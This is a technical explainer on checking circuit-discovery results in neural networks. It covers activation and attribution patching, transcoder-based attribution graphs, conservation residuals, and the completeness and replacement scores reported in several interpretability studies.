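# Conservation and consistency checks for circuit discovery in neural networks

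## What circuit discovery produces and what a check can test

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network carries out internally. It looks for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Conservation and consistency checks belong to the third step. They are possible because circuit discovery produces numbers as well as a diagram, and both arithmetic and experiment constrain what those numbers can be.

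### The network as a running sum

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and usually an MLP block (a small multilayer network), which processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP block add their outputs to the existing vectors instead of replacing them.

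Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The outputs of the heads within a layer also add independently. Software usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

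The running sum makes it natural to draw the network as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. In its graph, an edge shows where a node's output goes, and a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. Since earlier outputs stay in the stream, a node in layer 2 has a direct edge to a node in layer 11. Researchers can also choose finer nodes, such as single neurons.

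Contributions to a node's input add exactly, but the node then rescales that input (a step called layer normalization) and usually applies a nonlinear function. The joint effect of two contributions on the output can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### A running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

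That sentence is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect that John occurs twice. Four "S-Inhibition" heads then steer later heads' attention away from John, and "Name Mover" heads copy the name they attend to, Mary, into the output.

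Patching only detects nodes that process whatever differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects which nodes it finds. One common alternative keeps both names and changes who gives the drink: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John, so the logit difference should change sign instead of falling to around zero. This roughly doubles the total effect, which is the difference in the metric between the clean and corrupted prompts. A claim that a head accounts for 20% of the total effect is hard to interpret without knowing which corruption the researchers used.

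### Patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching measures a node's effect by replacing its activation with the one from a different run. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, then runs the clean prompt but overwrites one node's activation with the stored value. The rest of the network computes as usual, and the change in the logit difference is the node's score. The experimenter repeats the second run for each node. A finer version, path patching, lets the stored value reach only chosen later nodes, which gives a score for an edge.

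Noising swaps corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising swaps clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a node is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose node C fires only if A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising A alone does nothing because B is still clean.

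GPT-2 small has an either-or case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines noising with denoising to distinguish AND, OR and "ADDER" gates. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) trace the gap between noising and denoising to interaction, the part of an effect that depends on several nodes at once. The residual stream always provides a route around the patched node, and later nonlinear steps mix what passes through the node with what bypasses it.

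Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every node. The models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Attribution patching avoids the cost with a first-order estimate. For noising, it is

$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

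where $a$ is the node's activation, $m$ is the metric, and the gradient comes from the clean run. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all nodes together. The estimate is exact if the metric responds linearly to the activation between its two values, and otherwise it can be wrong by any amount. A more careful variant averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs.

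### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP block, trained to produce the same output from the same input with few active units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this work, write it as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

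Here $h$ is the MLP's input and $\tilde{h}'$ is an approximation of its output. The entries of $z$ are the features, and there are often at least 32 times as many of them as entries of $h$. The function $f$ keeps the features nonnegative, and training keeps most of them at zero. A feature's preactivation is its value before $f$ acts on it.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model at Anthropic with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore built a local replacement model. They held the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from the original run, and added to each MLP's reconstructed output the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. Every activation and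 logit then matches the original. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

If the nonlinear steps around the features are held fixed, each feature's preactivation is a linear function of what came before it. The attribution graph records these linear contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and the error nodes. Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they have outputs but no explained inputs. The value of each edge from a feature is that feature's activation times a fixed weight. Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them heavily before reading them.

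Because attention patterns are held fixed, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. In the Mary and John example, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Mover heads attend. An attribution graph for that sentence would omit this link, which is central to the mechanism, and every sum in the graph could still be correct.

### Scores, weighted graphs and subgraphs

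These methods produce different things to check. Patching and attribution patching score each node or edge, and each score is a claim about how much an intervention, such as swapping a head's activation, will change the logit difference. An attribution graph assigns a weight to every edge, and the weights on the edges into a node should account for that node's input.

Selecting a subgraph, such as the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues, implies that its parts perform the task and that nothing important is missing. Researchers usually select the subgraph by keeping the highest-scoring components. Li and Subramani tried cut-offs from the top 1% of nodes to the top 30%, so one set of scores can yield many circuits. Even accurate scores do not guarantee a good subgraph, because a backup head scores low under noising while the head it backs up is working, and a cut-off may well discard it.

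### Identities and predictions

Some checks are identities, meaning that the two sides are equal by definition, whatever the network does. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, and before any edge is dropped, the contributions to a feature sum exactly to its preactivation minus a bias term. If they don't, the error is in how the sum was computed. The code may have omitted the bias, a threshold may have removed small edges, or low-precision arithmetic may have rounded them. The difference between the two sides is the conservation residual, usually given as a percentage of what the contributions should sum to.

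Other checks test predictions. Attribution patching predicts the result of exact patching, and an attribution graph predicts what will happen when someone suppresses a feature in the original network. Both predictions can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the network may respond nonlinearly or may use a different mechanism from the one in the replacement model. Either result is evidence about the circuit, but a success is evidence only for the prompts and interventions tested.

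A graph can pass an identity check and still explain little of the model's computation. If a broken transcoder always output zero, the error nodes would carry the entire output of every MLP. Each node's inputs would still sum correctly and the logits would still match the original, but the graph would contain no features. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar case when they traced a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the model's refusal back to its source, even though the sums still held.

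Running an experiment also does not guarantee that it tests a prediction. Ameisen and colleagues validate their graphs by suppressing a feature and measuring the features downstream. They acknowledge that with attention patterns fixed, direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the intervention passes through the same linear weights that define the edge. If feature A excites B and B excites C, a drop in B after suppressing A is nearly guaranteed, so the real test is whether C drops too.

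Changing a definition can also turn a prediction into an identity. The claim that the effects of separate nodes add up to the total effect is substantive and often false. But if a researcher labels the difference "interaction" and includes it in the sum, the sum always equals the total effect, and only the size of the interaction term is informative.

### Three meanings of "completeness"

The literature uses "completeness" for three largely unrelated properties. In work on integrated gradients, a method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the output. A plainer name is the sum-to-output property.

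Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score for attribution graphs, which measures the share of node inputs that do not come from error nodes and gives more weight to nodes that influence the output more. The graph from the broken transcoder would have a very low completeness score, even though it would balance perfectly.

Wang and colleagues define completeness, or less ambiguously circuit completeness, as a circuit containing all the nodes the model uses for the task. Their example is a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour but contains only half of what the model uses. They therefore require the circuit and the whole model to perform alike after the same knockouts. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model, $|F(C \setminus K) -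 F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the example, removing the known sub-circuit from both leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model can still do the task with the other copy, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

Usage is still drifting. *DifFRACT* measures what it calls "graph completeness" by the gap left after thresholding and pruning, which is a conservation residual.

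### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, since a bookkeeping error that simple addition would have caught can spoil every experiment that builds on the same numbers. The order of cost is roughly this:

1. Add up each node's inputs and compare the sum with its preactivation. This needs only the graph and the stored activations.
2. Add up the gradient-based scores and compare the sum with the change in the metric, at the cost of a run on each prompt.
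3. Patch the nodes one at a time and compare the sum of their effects with the total effect. This takes one run per node.
4. Compare the approximate scores with exact patching, reusing those runs where possible.
5. Ablate features in the original model and compare the results with the attribution graph.
6. Ablate everything outside the circuit over a whole set of prompts. One such score is cheap, but a search for missing parts faces exponentially many subsets.
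7. Rewrite the weights in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged, for example by rotating the residual stream and every matrix that touches it, and run the discovery method again.
8. Repeat the discovery several times, on fresh samples of prompts and with other reasonable settings, and compare the circuits.

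## Checking that each node's inputs add up, and how much is error

The check that takes the least compute adds up the contributions to a feature's preactivation, and a short derivation justifies it. The terms of the sum also show how much of the feature's input comes from error nodes.

### Deriving the identity

Take one transcoder feature as the target and call it $t$. Its preactivation $p_t$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $e_t$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) with the transcoder's input, plus a bias. The input is the normalized residual stream, which is a sum of vectors that earlier parts of the network wrote. In the local replacement model, each of those vectors reaches the target through linear steps only:

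- The output of an earlier MLP is a sum of decoder vectors (columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$), one for each active feature and scaled by its activation, plus a bias and the reconstruction error.
- An attention head with a fixed attention pattern takes a weighted sum of vectors from different positions and multiplies it by a fixed matrix.
- Layer normalization subtracts the mean, which is a linear step, and divides by the spread, which is not. *DifFRACT* therefore recomputes the mean but keeps the divisor from the original run.

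Let $J_{s\to t}$ be the matrix that carries a vector from a source $s$ to the target's input. Ameisen and colleagues expand it as a sum over all routes between the two. At each step a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight and the head's matrix. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, the edge weight is

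$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = e_t^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, d_s.$$

The factor $w_{s\to t}$ is called a virtual weight, because it acts like a direct connection between two features although no single parameter of the network has that value. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so their edges are simply $e_t^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, v$, where $v$ is the embedding or the error vector. Whatever depends on none of these sources goes into a constant $c_t$. The identity is then

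$$p_t - c_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

One backward pass from $p_t$ gives every edge into the target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calculates each source's edge by multiplying the gradient where the source writes its output by the vector it writes. The gradient must not flow back through the MLPs. If feature A drives feature B and B drives the target, a gradient through B's MLP would add B's effect to A's edge, and B's own edge would count the same effect again.

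For example, a feature might have a preactivation of 3.5 and a constant of 0.4. Two earlier features contribute 3.1 and −1.2, an error node contributes 0.9, and an embedding contributes 0.3. These four edges sum to 3.1, which equals the preactivation minus the constant (3.5 − 0.4).

### Activations, biases and error nodes

The identity holds for the preactivation because everything up to that point is linear. It can fail for the activation because the function $f$ sets negative values to zero. If the edges and the constant add up to −2, the preactivation is −2 but the activation is 0. The common choice of $f$, a ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged, so for an active feature the sum equals both the preactivation and the activation. *DifFRACT* points out that decomposing the preactivation also shows what kept an inactive feature off.

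Biases are the easiest thing to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues write their encoder without a bias and equate the preactivation with the sum of the incoming edges. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training transcoders, gives both the encoder and the decoder a bias. Someone who checks one of its graphs against the formula without biases will find a gap even if every edge is right. In the example above, comparing 3.1 with 3.5 instead of with 3.1 would look like an 11% error.

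The full constant has many parts. In *DifFRACT* it includes:

- the target's encoder bias
- the decoder biases of all earlier transcoders, carried forward to the target
- the biases inside every attention layer
- the fixed shifts that the model adds after normalization
- small corrections for rounding in the attention calculation.

The attention layer in the target's own block has to be handled separately. It writes to the residual stream after the last point where the backward pass stores a gradient, so code that loops over the stored gradients would miss its biases.

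A reconstruction error is also a fixed vector on a given prompt, so the identity would still hold if the error were moved into $c_t$. Keeping it in a separate error node shows what the transcoders missed. For the same reason, *DifFRACT* keeps decoder biases out of the error nodes. Including them would be mathematically equivalent, but the error nodes would no longer measure only the transcoder's failures.

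If a graph leaves out error nodes, a node's inputs no longer add up to its preactivation. Without the 0.9 in the example, the remaining edges sum to 2.2 instead of 3.1, a shortfall of 29%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls its graphs a "complete additive explanation", but it lists only embeddings, active features and output logits as nodes, and it drops edges below a threshold. A sum without error nodes can be exact for a replacement model that runs on transcoder outputs alone, but it generally cannot match the original model's preactivations, which also depend on what the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

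The notation for edges can mislead in a similar way. Draye and colleagues write an edge as the product of a decoder vector, a Jacobian (the matrix $J$ above) and an encoder vector, with no separate factor for the activation. The formula balances only if the decoder vector already includes the activation. Otherwise the product is a virtual weight, and virtual weights do not sum to any particular quantity.

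### The 2024 theorem

The identity covers one step, from a target back to its direct inputs. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already proved a version that goes back to the start of the network. They studied GPT-2 small, using transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. A sparse autoencoder is built like a transcoder but reconstructs its own input.

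In their graph, a feature $u$ has activation $a_u = \text{ReLU}(\sum_v k_{v,u}\, a_v)$, where $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$. The attribution score of a node $v$ for the root $t$, the output of interest, is its activation times the gradient:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}.$$

According to the theorem, the root's activation equals the sum of the scores of all the leaves, which are the nodes without inputs: $a_t = \sum_{\text{leaves}} \text{attr}_{v,t}$. The proof uses the fact that ReLU doesn't change positive values, so an active feature's activation can be written as a plain sum without it. Inactive features contribute zero. One then replaces each term with its own sum and repeats until only leaves remain.

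This version uses activations instead of preactivations, which is valid because the proof assumes the features are active. It has no bias term, so if the encoders have biases, the theorem needs to include each bias as a separate contributor, as Ge and colleagues do in an appendix.

Ge and colleagues used the theorem to measure how much of the root's activation a pruned subgraph still accounted for, rather than to check that the inputs add up. They deleted all the error nodes, since nobody can interpret them, then removed features with low scores and took the sum over the remaining leaves. Because this method needs no ablation, backup heads cannot distort the result, but the result also cannot be used to predict how the model would behave with the rest of the network ablated.

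Pruning can also make the sum exceed the true activation. The pruning algorithm, as printed in the paper, compares signed scores with a positive threshold, so it removes every node whose net effect is negative. In the running example, it would remove the −1.2 edge and raise the total from 3.1 to 4.3.

Large contributions of opposite sign are common enough to matter. Ge and colleagues examined a feature that is active inside square brackets. At three positions in a nested example, a single opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of the examined feature's activation. The third position comes after the inner bracket has closed, and closing-bracket features reduce the activation. A share above 100% is therefore not a sign of a mistake, as long as the graph still includes the negative contributions.

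### Measuring the residual at each stage

The conservation residual, as a fraction of the quantity to be explained, is

$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_s A_{s\to t} - (p_t - c_t)\right|}{|p_t - c_t|}.$$

One should first run the local replacement model and compare its output with the original model's. *DifFRACT* did this for FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four denoising steps. Replacing the model at the last step gave practically the same output, with a cosine similarity of 1.0000 (1 means the same direction). Replacing it at the first step gave a similarity of 0.985, because the three later steps amplified small rounding differences.

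The residual is most useful if one computes it at four points:

1. **Before any threshold.** Sum every edge into the target. Only rounding error should remain, so a larger gap points to a bug, such as a missing bias or a gradient that leaks through an MLP.
2. **After thresholding.** Sum the edges that survived the cut-off. The increase is the total of the small edges.
3. **After merging positions.** The same feature can be active at many positions, and researchers often combine these copies into one node. The residual should not change.
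4. **After pruning.** Sum the edges in the final graph, which is the one that people will read.

Thresholding does not preserve the sum of a node's inputs. *DifFRACT* drops edges with magnitude below 0.001 and features with activation below 0.001. One such edge is negligible, but an image in this model has 1,024 positions, and each can supply many small edges.

Limits on computation can also remove part of the sum. *DifFRACT* stops after 1,000 backward passes because tracing the inputs of every feature would take too long. The graph then contains features whose effects it has traced but whose inputs it has not. It collects the contributions of these features in "truncation-error" nodes, which keeps the sum intact except where a collected total falls below the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* saves memory by restricting attribution to the 7,500 most influential features. The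 contributions of the other features are missing from the sums unless some node collects them.

Merging positions preserves the sum exactly because it only regroups the terms. But it can hide structure, since a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another may end up with an edge near zero. *DifFRACT* merges only after building the graph, because merging first would make the search miss any source whose contributions cancelled. For image features, merging reduced the median graph from 10,356 nodes to 900.

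Pruning then cut those graphs to a median of 310 nodes. It ranks nodes by their influence on the target and keeps the top ones until they cover 80% of the total influence, then keeps edges covering 98% of what remains. This discards real contributions, so the sum changes. Error nodes are exempt from node pruning. If pruning removed them too, the residual would not show whether the missing part had been explained before pruning.

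### Residuals in three image generators

*DifFRACT* reports residuals for 86 target features in FLUX.1 schnell, which processes image positions and prompt tokens in two parallel streams. The targets come from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample.

| Targets | Before pruning: mean | Median | Range | After pruning: mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream (51) | 7.9% | 6.5% | 0.4–28.8% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 1.2–30.6% |
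| Text stream (35) | 5.1% | 4.2% | under 0.1–29.7% | 9.1% | 8.3% | under 0.1–29.1% |

"Before pruning" here means after thresholding. The paper attributes almost all of this residual to the threshold rather than to rounding. The model runs in bfloat16, a number format with about three significant decimal digits, but retracing four targets at higher precision changed the residual by at most 0.35 percentage points.

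That rules out rounding for those four targets, but a run with the threshold set to zero would be a stronger test of whether the inputs are counted correctly, because a forgotten bias worth 2% of the total could easily go unnoticed in a residual of 6%.

Pruning raised the residual by about four percentage points on average, a modest increase given that it removed roughly nine in ten edges. For some targets, it reduced the residual. The text-stream maximum in the table fell from 29.7% to 29.1%, so the residual must have shrunk for the target that had the largest one before pruning.

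This kind of improvement is accidental, as the running example shows. If a threshold removed the −1.2 edge, the sum would be 4.3, which is 39% too high. Removing the error edge as well would lower it to 3.4, and removing the embedding edge would make it exactly 3.1, leaving one of the four edges and a residual of zero. A low residual after pruning is therefore weak evidence unless the residual was also low before pruning, and reporting the total size of the removed edges alongside it is helpful.

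The wide range in the table has a less interesting cause. Dividing by a small $p_t - c_t$ turns even a small gap into a large percentage. *DifFRACT* repeated the tracing on two other image generators, with 80 image-stream graphs for each, and the percentages rose sharply:

| Model | Mean residual before pruning | Median | Median size of $p_t - c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell (image targets) | 7.9% | 6.5% | 50.5 |
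| FLUX.1 dev | 25.1% | 20.3% | 11.8 |
| SD3.5-medium | 60.6% | 42.6% | 1.8 |

The median absolute gap was 2.55 in FLUX.1 dev, slightly less than the 3.10 in FLUX.1 schnell, but the quantity to be explained was only about a quarter as large in dev. In SD3.5-medium, that quantity was below 2 in 45 of the 80 graphs. The other 35 graphs still had a median residual of 26.5%, so small denominators do not fully explain the residuals. The same threshold of 0.001 is also stricter in a model whose feature activations are about ten times smaller. A threshold proportional to the target's preactivation would make such comparisons fairer, since the absolute size of a feature's activation partly reflects how the transcoder scales it.

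Error nodes include a transcoder's mistakes in the sum, so the residual reflects only what the graph-building code dropped. Poor transcoders therefore do not explain the residual either. SD3.5-medium had a residual more than twice as large as FLUX.1 dev's, even though its transcoders reconstructed the image stream more accurately.

### How much of the sum is error

Since the contributions add up to a known total, each type of source has a share of it. *DifFRACT* computed these shares for the pruned graphs of its 86 targets. The shares are signed, so a negative edge lowers the share of its type. The shares and the two losses add up to 100%.

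| Targets | Features | Error nodes | Input embeddings | Lost to thresholds | Lost to pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stream | 84.1% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Image stream | 46.1% | 30.1% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| All | 61.6% | 19.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The two streams had fairly similar residuals, which hide a large difference in how much their graphs explain. Features supply most of the input to a text-stream target but less than half of the input to an image-stream target.

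The error column combines reconstruction errors with truncation errors from unexplored features. It helps to know which is large before deciding what to do next, because more backward passes reduce truncation error but reducing reconstruction error requires better transcoders.

Averages of signed numbers can understate error. Thresholds changed the sums for text-stream targets by only 0.7% on average, although the mean residual before pruning was 5.1%. The sums must have been too high for some targets and too low for others, so the gaps nearly cancelled. For image-stream targets the two figures are close (7.5% and 7.9%), which means the thresholds nearly always pushed the sum in the same direction.

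Cancellation can also happen among a single node's inputs. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5, their combined signed share is zero, even though the target's value depends heavily on both. An alternative is to add up absolute values, which can't cancel. In the running example, the error node's signed share is 0.9 out of 3.1, or 29%. The absolute values of the four edges add up to 5.5, so its absolute share is 16%.

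Both figures are correct. The signed share is the error node's contribution as a fraction of the target's final value, while the absolute share is the magnitude of that contribution as a fraction of the summed magnitudes of all contributions to the target. A paper that reports "the error share" should specify which one it uses.

### From one node to the whole graph

Ameisen and colleagues use absolute shares to score entire graphs. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. Let $\hat{A}$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of $\hat{A}$ is the strength of a one-step path, and an entry of $\hat{A}^2$ is the combined strength of all two-step paths between two nodes. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

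$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the network. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output logit's row of $B$. If the graph has several logits, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. Testing whether a node with high influence matters to the original model requires ablation experiments.

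Two scores follow from this matrix, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of both. The influence matrix turns the completeness score into a formula. If $q_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output and $r_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t q_t (1 - r_t)}{\sum_t q_t}.$$

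The sum covers features and logits, which are the nodes that have inputs. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that traces back to the embeddings through features alone. Every path back from the output ends at an embedding or an error node, so the replacement score equals the total influence of the embeddings, and the rest comes from the error nodes.

The two scores differ in the running example if the output depends only on the target feature and each of the two source features receives 20% of its input from error nodes and 80% from embeddings. The share of input that comes from features and embeddings is then 84% for the target, 80% for each source, and 100% for the output. Averaging these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output and with the output's own weight set to 1, gives a completeness score of 0.88. For the replacement score, the source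 features supply 78% of the target's input, and 80% of that comes from embeddings. The direct embedding edge adds another 5%, which gives a score of 0.68. The replacement score is lower because it excludes every path that contains an error node, while completeness averages the non-error share of each node's input.

### Scores for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The transcoders described so far are per-layer, meaning each one reconstructs a single MLP. The main design in *Circuit Tracing* is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The edge weight between two features therefore sums the source's contributions from every layer it writes to before the target reads.

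Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on their 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. They give these scores for a representative prompt, on which the model completes a sentence about patent examiners' interviews with the word "telephone":

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so a typical node in either graph gets about a fifth of its input from error nodes. The replacement scores are far apart, and path length probably explains most of the difference. For another prompt, the average path from an embedding to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If each step keeps a fraction of the influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$.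 Both are close to the reported values, but the calculation mixes two prompts, so it is only a rough guide.

Shorter paths are easier to read but not always more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapses these into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. The cross-layer design would then have a higher replacement score partly because it leaves out real steps.

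### The effect of pruning on the scores

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The loss from pruning then shows up as a lower completeness score instead of a larger residual. They give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym. The threshold is the share of the total influence that the remaining nodes must cover:

| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
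|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input comes from error nodes or from nodes that are no longer shown.

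Pruning does not change the weights of the edges that remain, so a feature's remaining inputs usually do not add up to its preactivation. A reader can account for the difference only if the software outputs the total removed from each node's inputs, either as an extra error edge or as a separate number.

### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are well above those in *Circuit Tracing*, even though these transcoders explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the open-source transcoders are better.

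Using absolute values also creates a subtler problem, because it treats errors and features differently. A graph normally has one error node per layer and position, which combines everything the transcoder missed there into a single vector. Opposing effects within that vector cancel before the absolute value is taken, whereas features enter the total one by one, so their opposing effects do not cancel.

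In the running example, the error node's absolute share is 16% when the two features have separate edges of 3.1 and −1.2. Merging them into a single node with an edge of 1.9 raises the share to 29%, although the network's computation and the signed sum are unchanged. Merging positions or grouping features can therefore lower a completeness score without affecting the residual. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would put the error share at 21% for the separate edges.

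More active features can instead raise the score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* traced graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both scores increased with conversation length. One suggested explanation is that longer conversations spread the computation over more feature nodes, but the paper does not test it. Until someone does, a higher score on longer prompts is poor evidence that the features explain those prompts better.

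The definitions of the two scores also vary. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, lets users sort features into named groups. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its versions of the scores credit only grouped features. An ungrouped feature counts against the score just as an error node does, even if the transcoder reconstructed it perfectly. Neuronpedia's scores depend on how much of the graph a person has labelled as well as how much the transcoders captured, so a completeness of 0.7 can describe very different graphs on Neuronpedia and in *Circuit Tracing*.

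## Checking that gradient-based scores sum to the change in output

In an attribution graph, the contributions from a node's inputs sum to its pre-activation value because the nonlinear steps between nodes are frozen. Attribution patching does not freeze them, so its scores sum to the total effect only if one adds the right scores and takes the gradients at the right points.

### The sum-to-output property and related axioms

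Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of scores $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, one per input feature, relative to a baseline input $x'$. For a network $F$ and an input $x$, the sum-to-output property is

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

They list it alongside four other axioms:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature has a nonzero score.
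- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature that the function does not depend on has a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

Multiplying the change in a feature by its gradient at the input violates sensitivity (a). Take $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$, so the gradient at the input is zero and so is the score. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

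$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is the change in output. The scores always sum to the change in output because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's small changes along a path gives its total change.

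The flat-gradient problem also arises in circuit discovery. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* considers using the KL divergence as the quantity to explain. This divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. At the clean prompt, it is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every edge a score of zero, however large the total effect.

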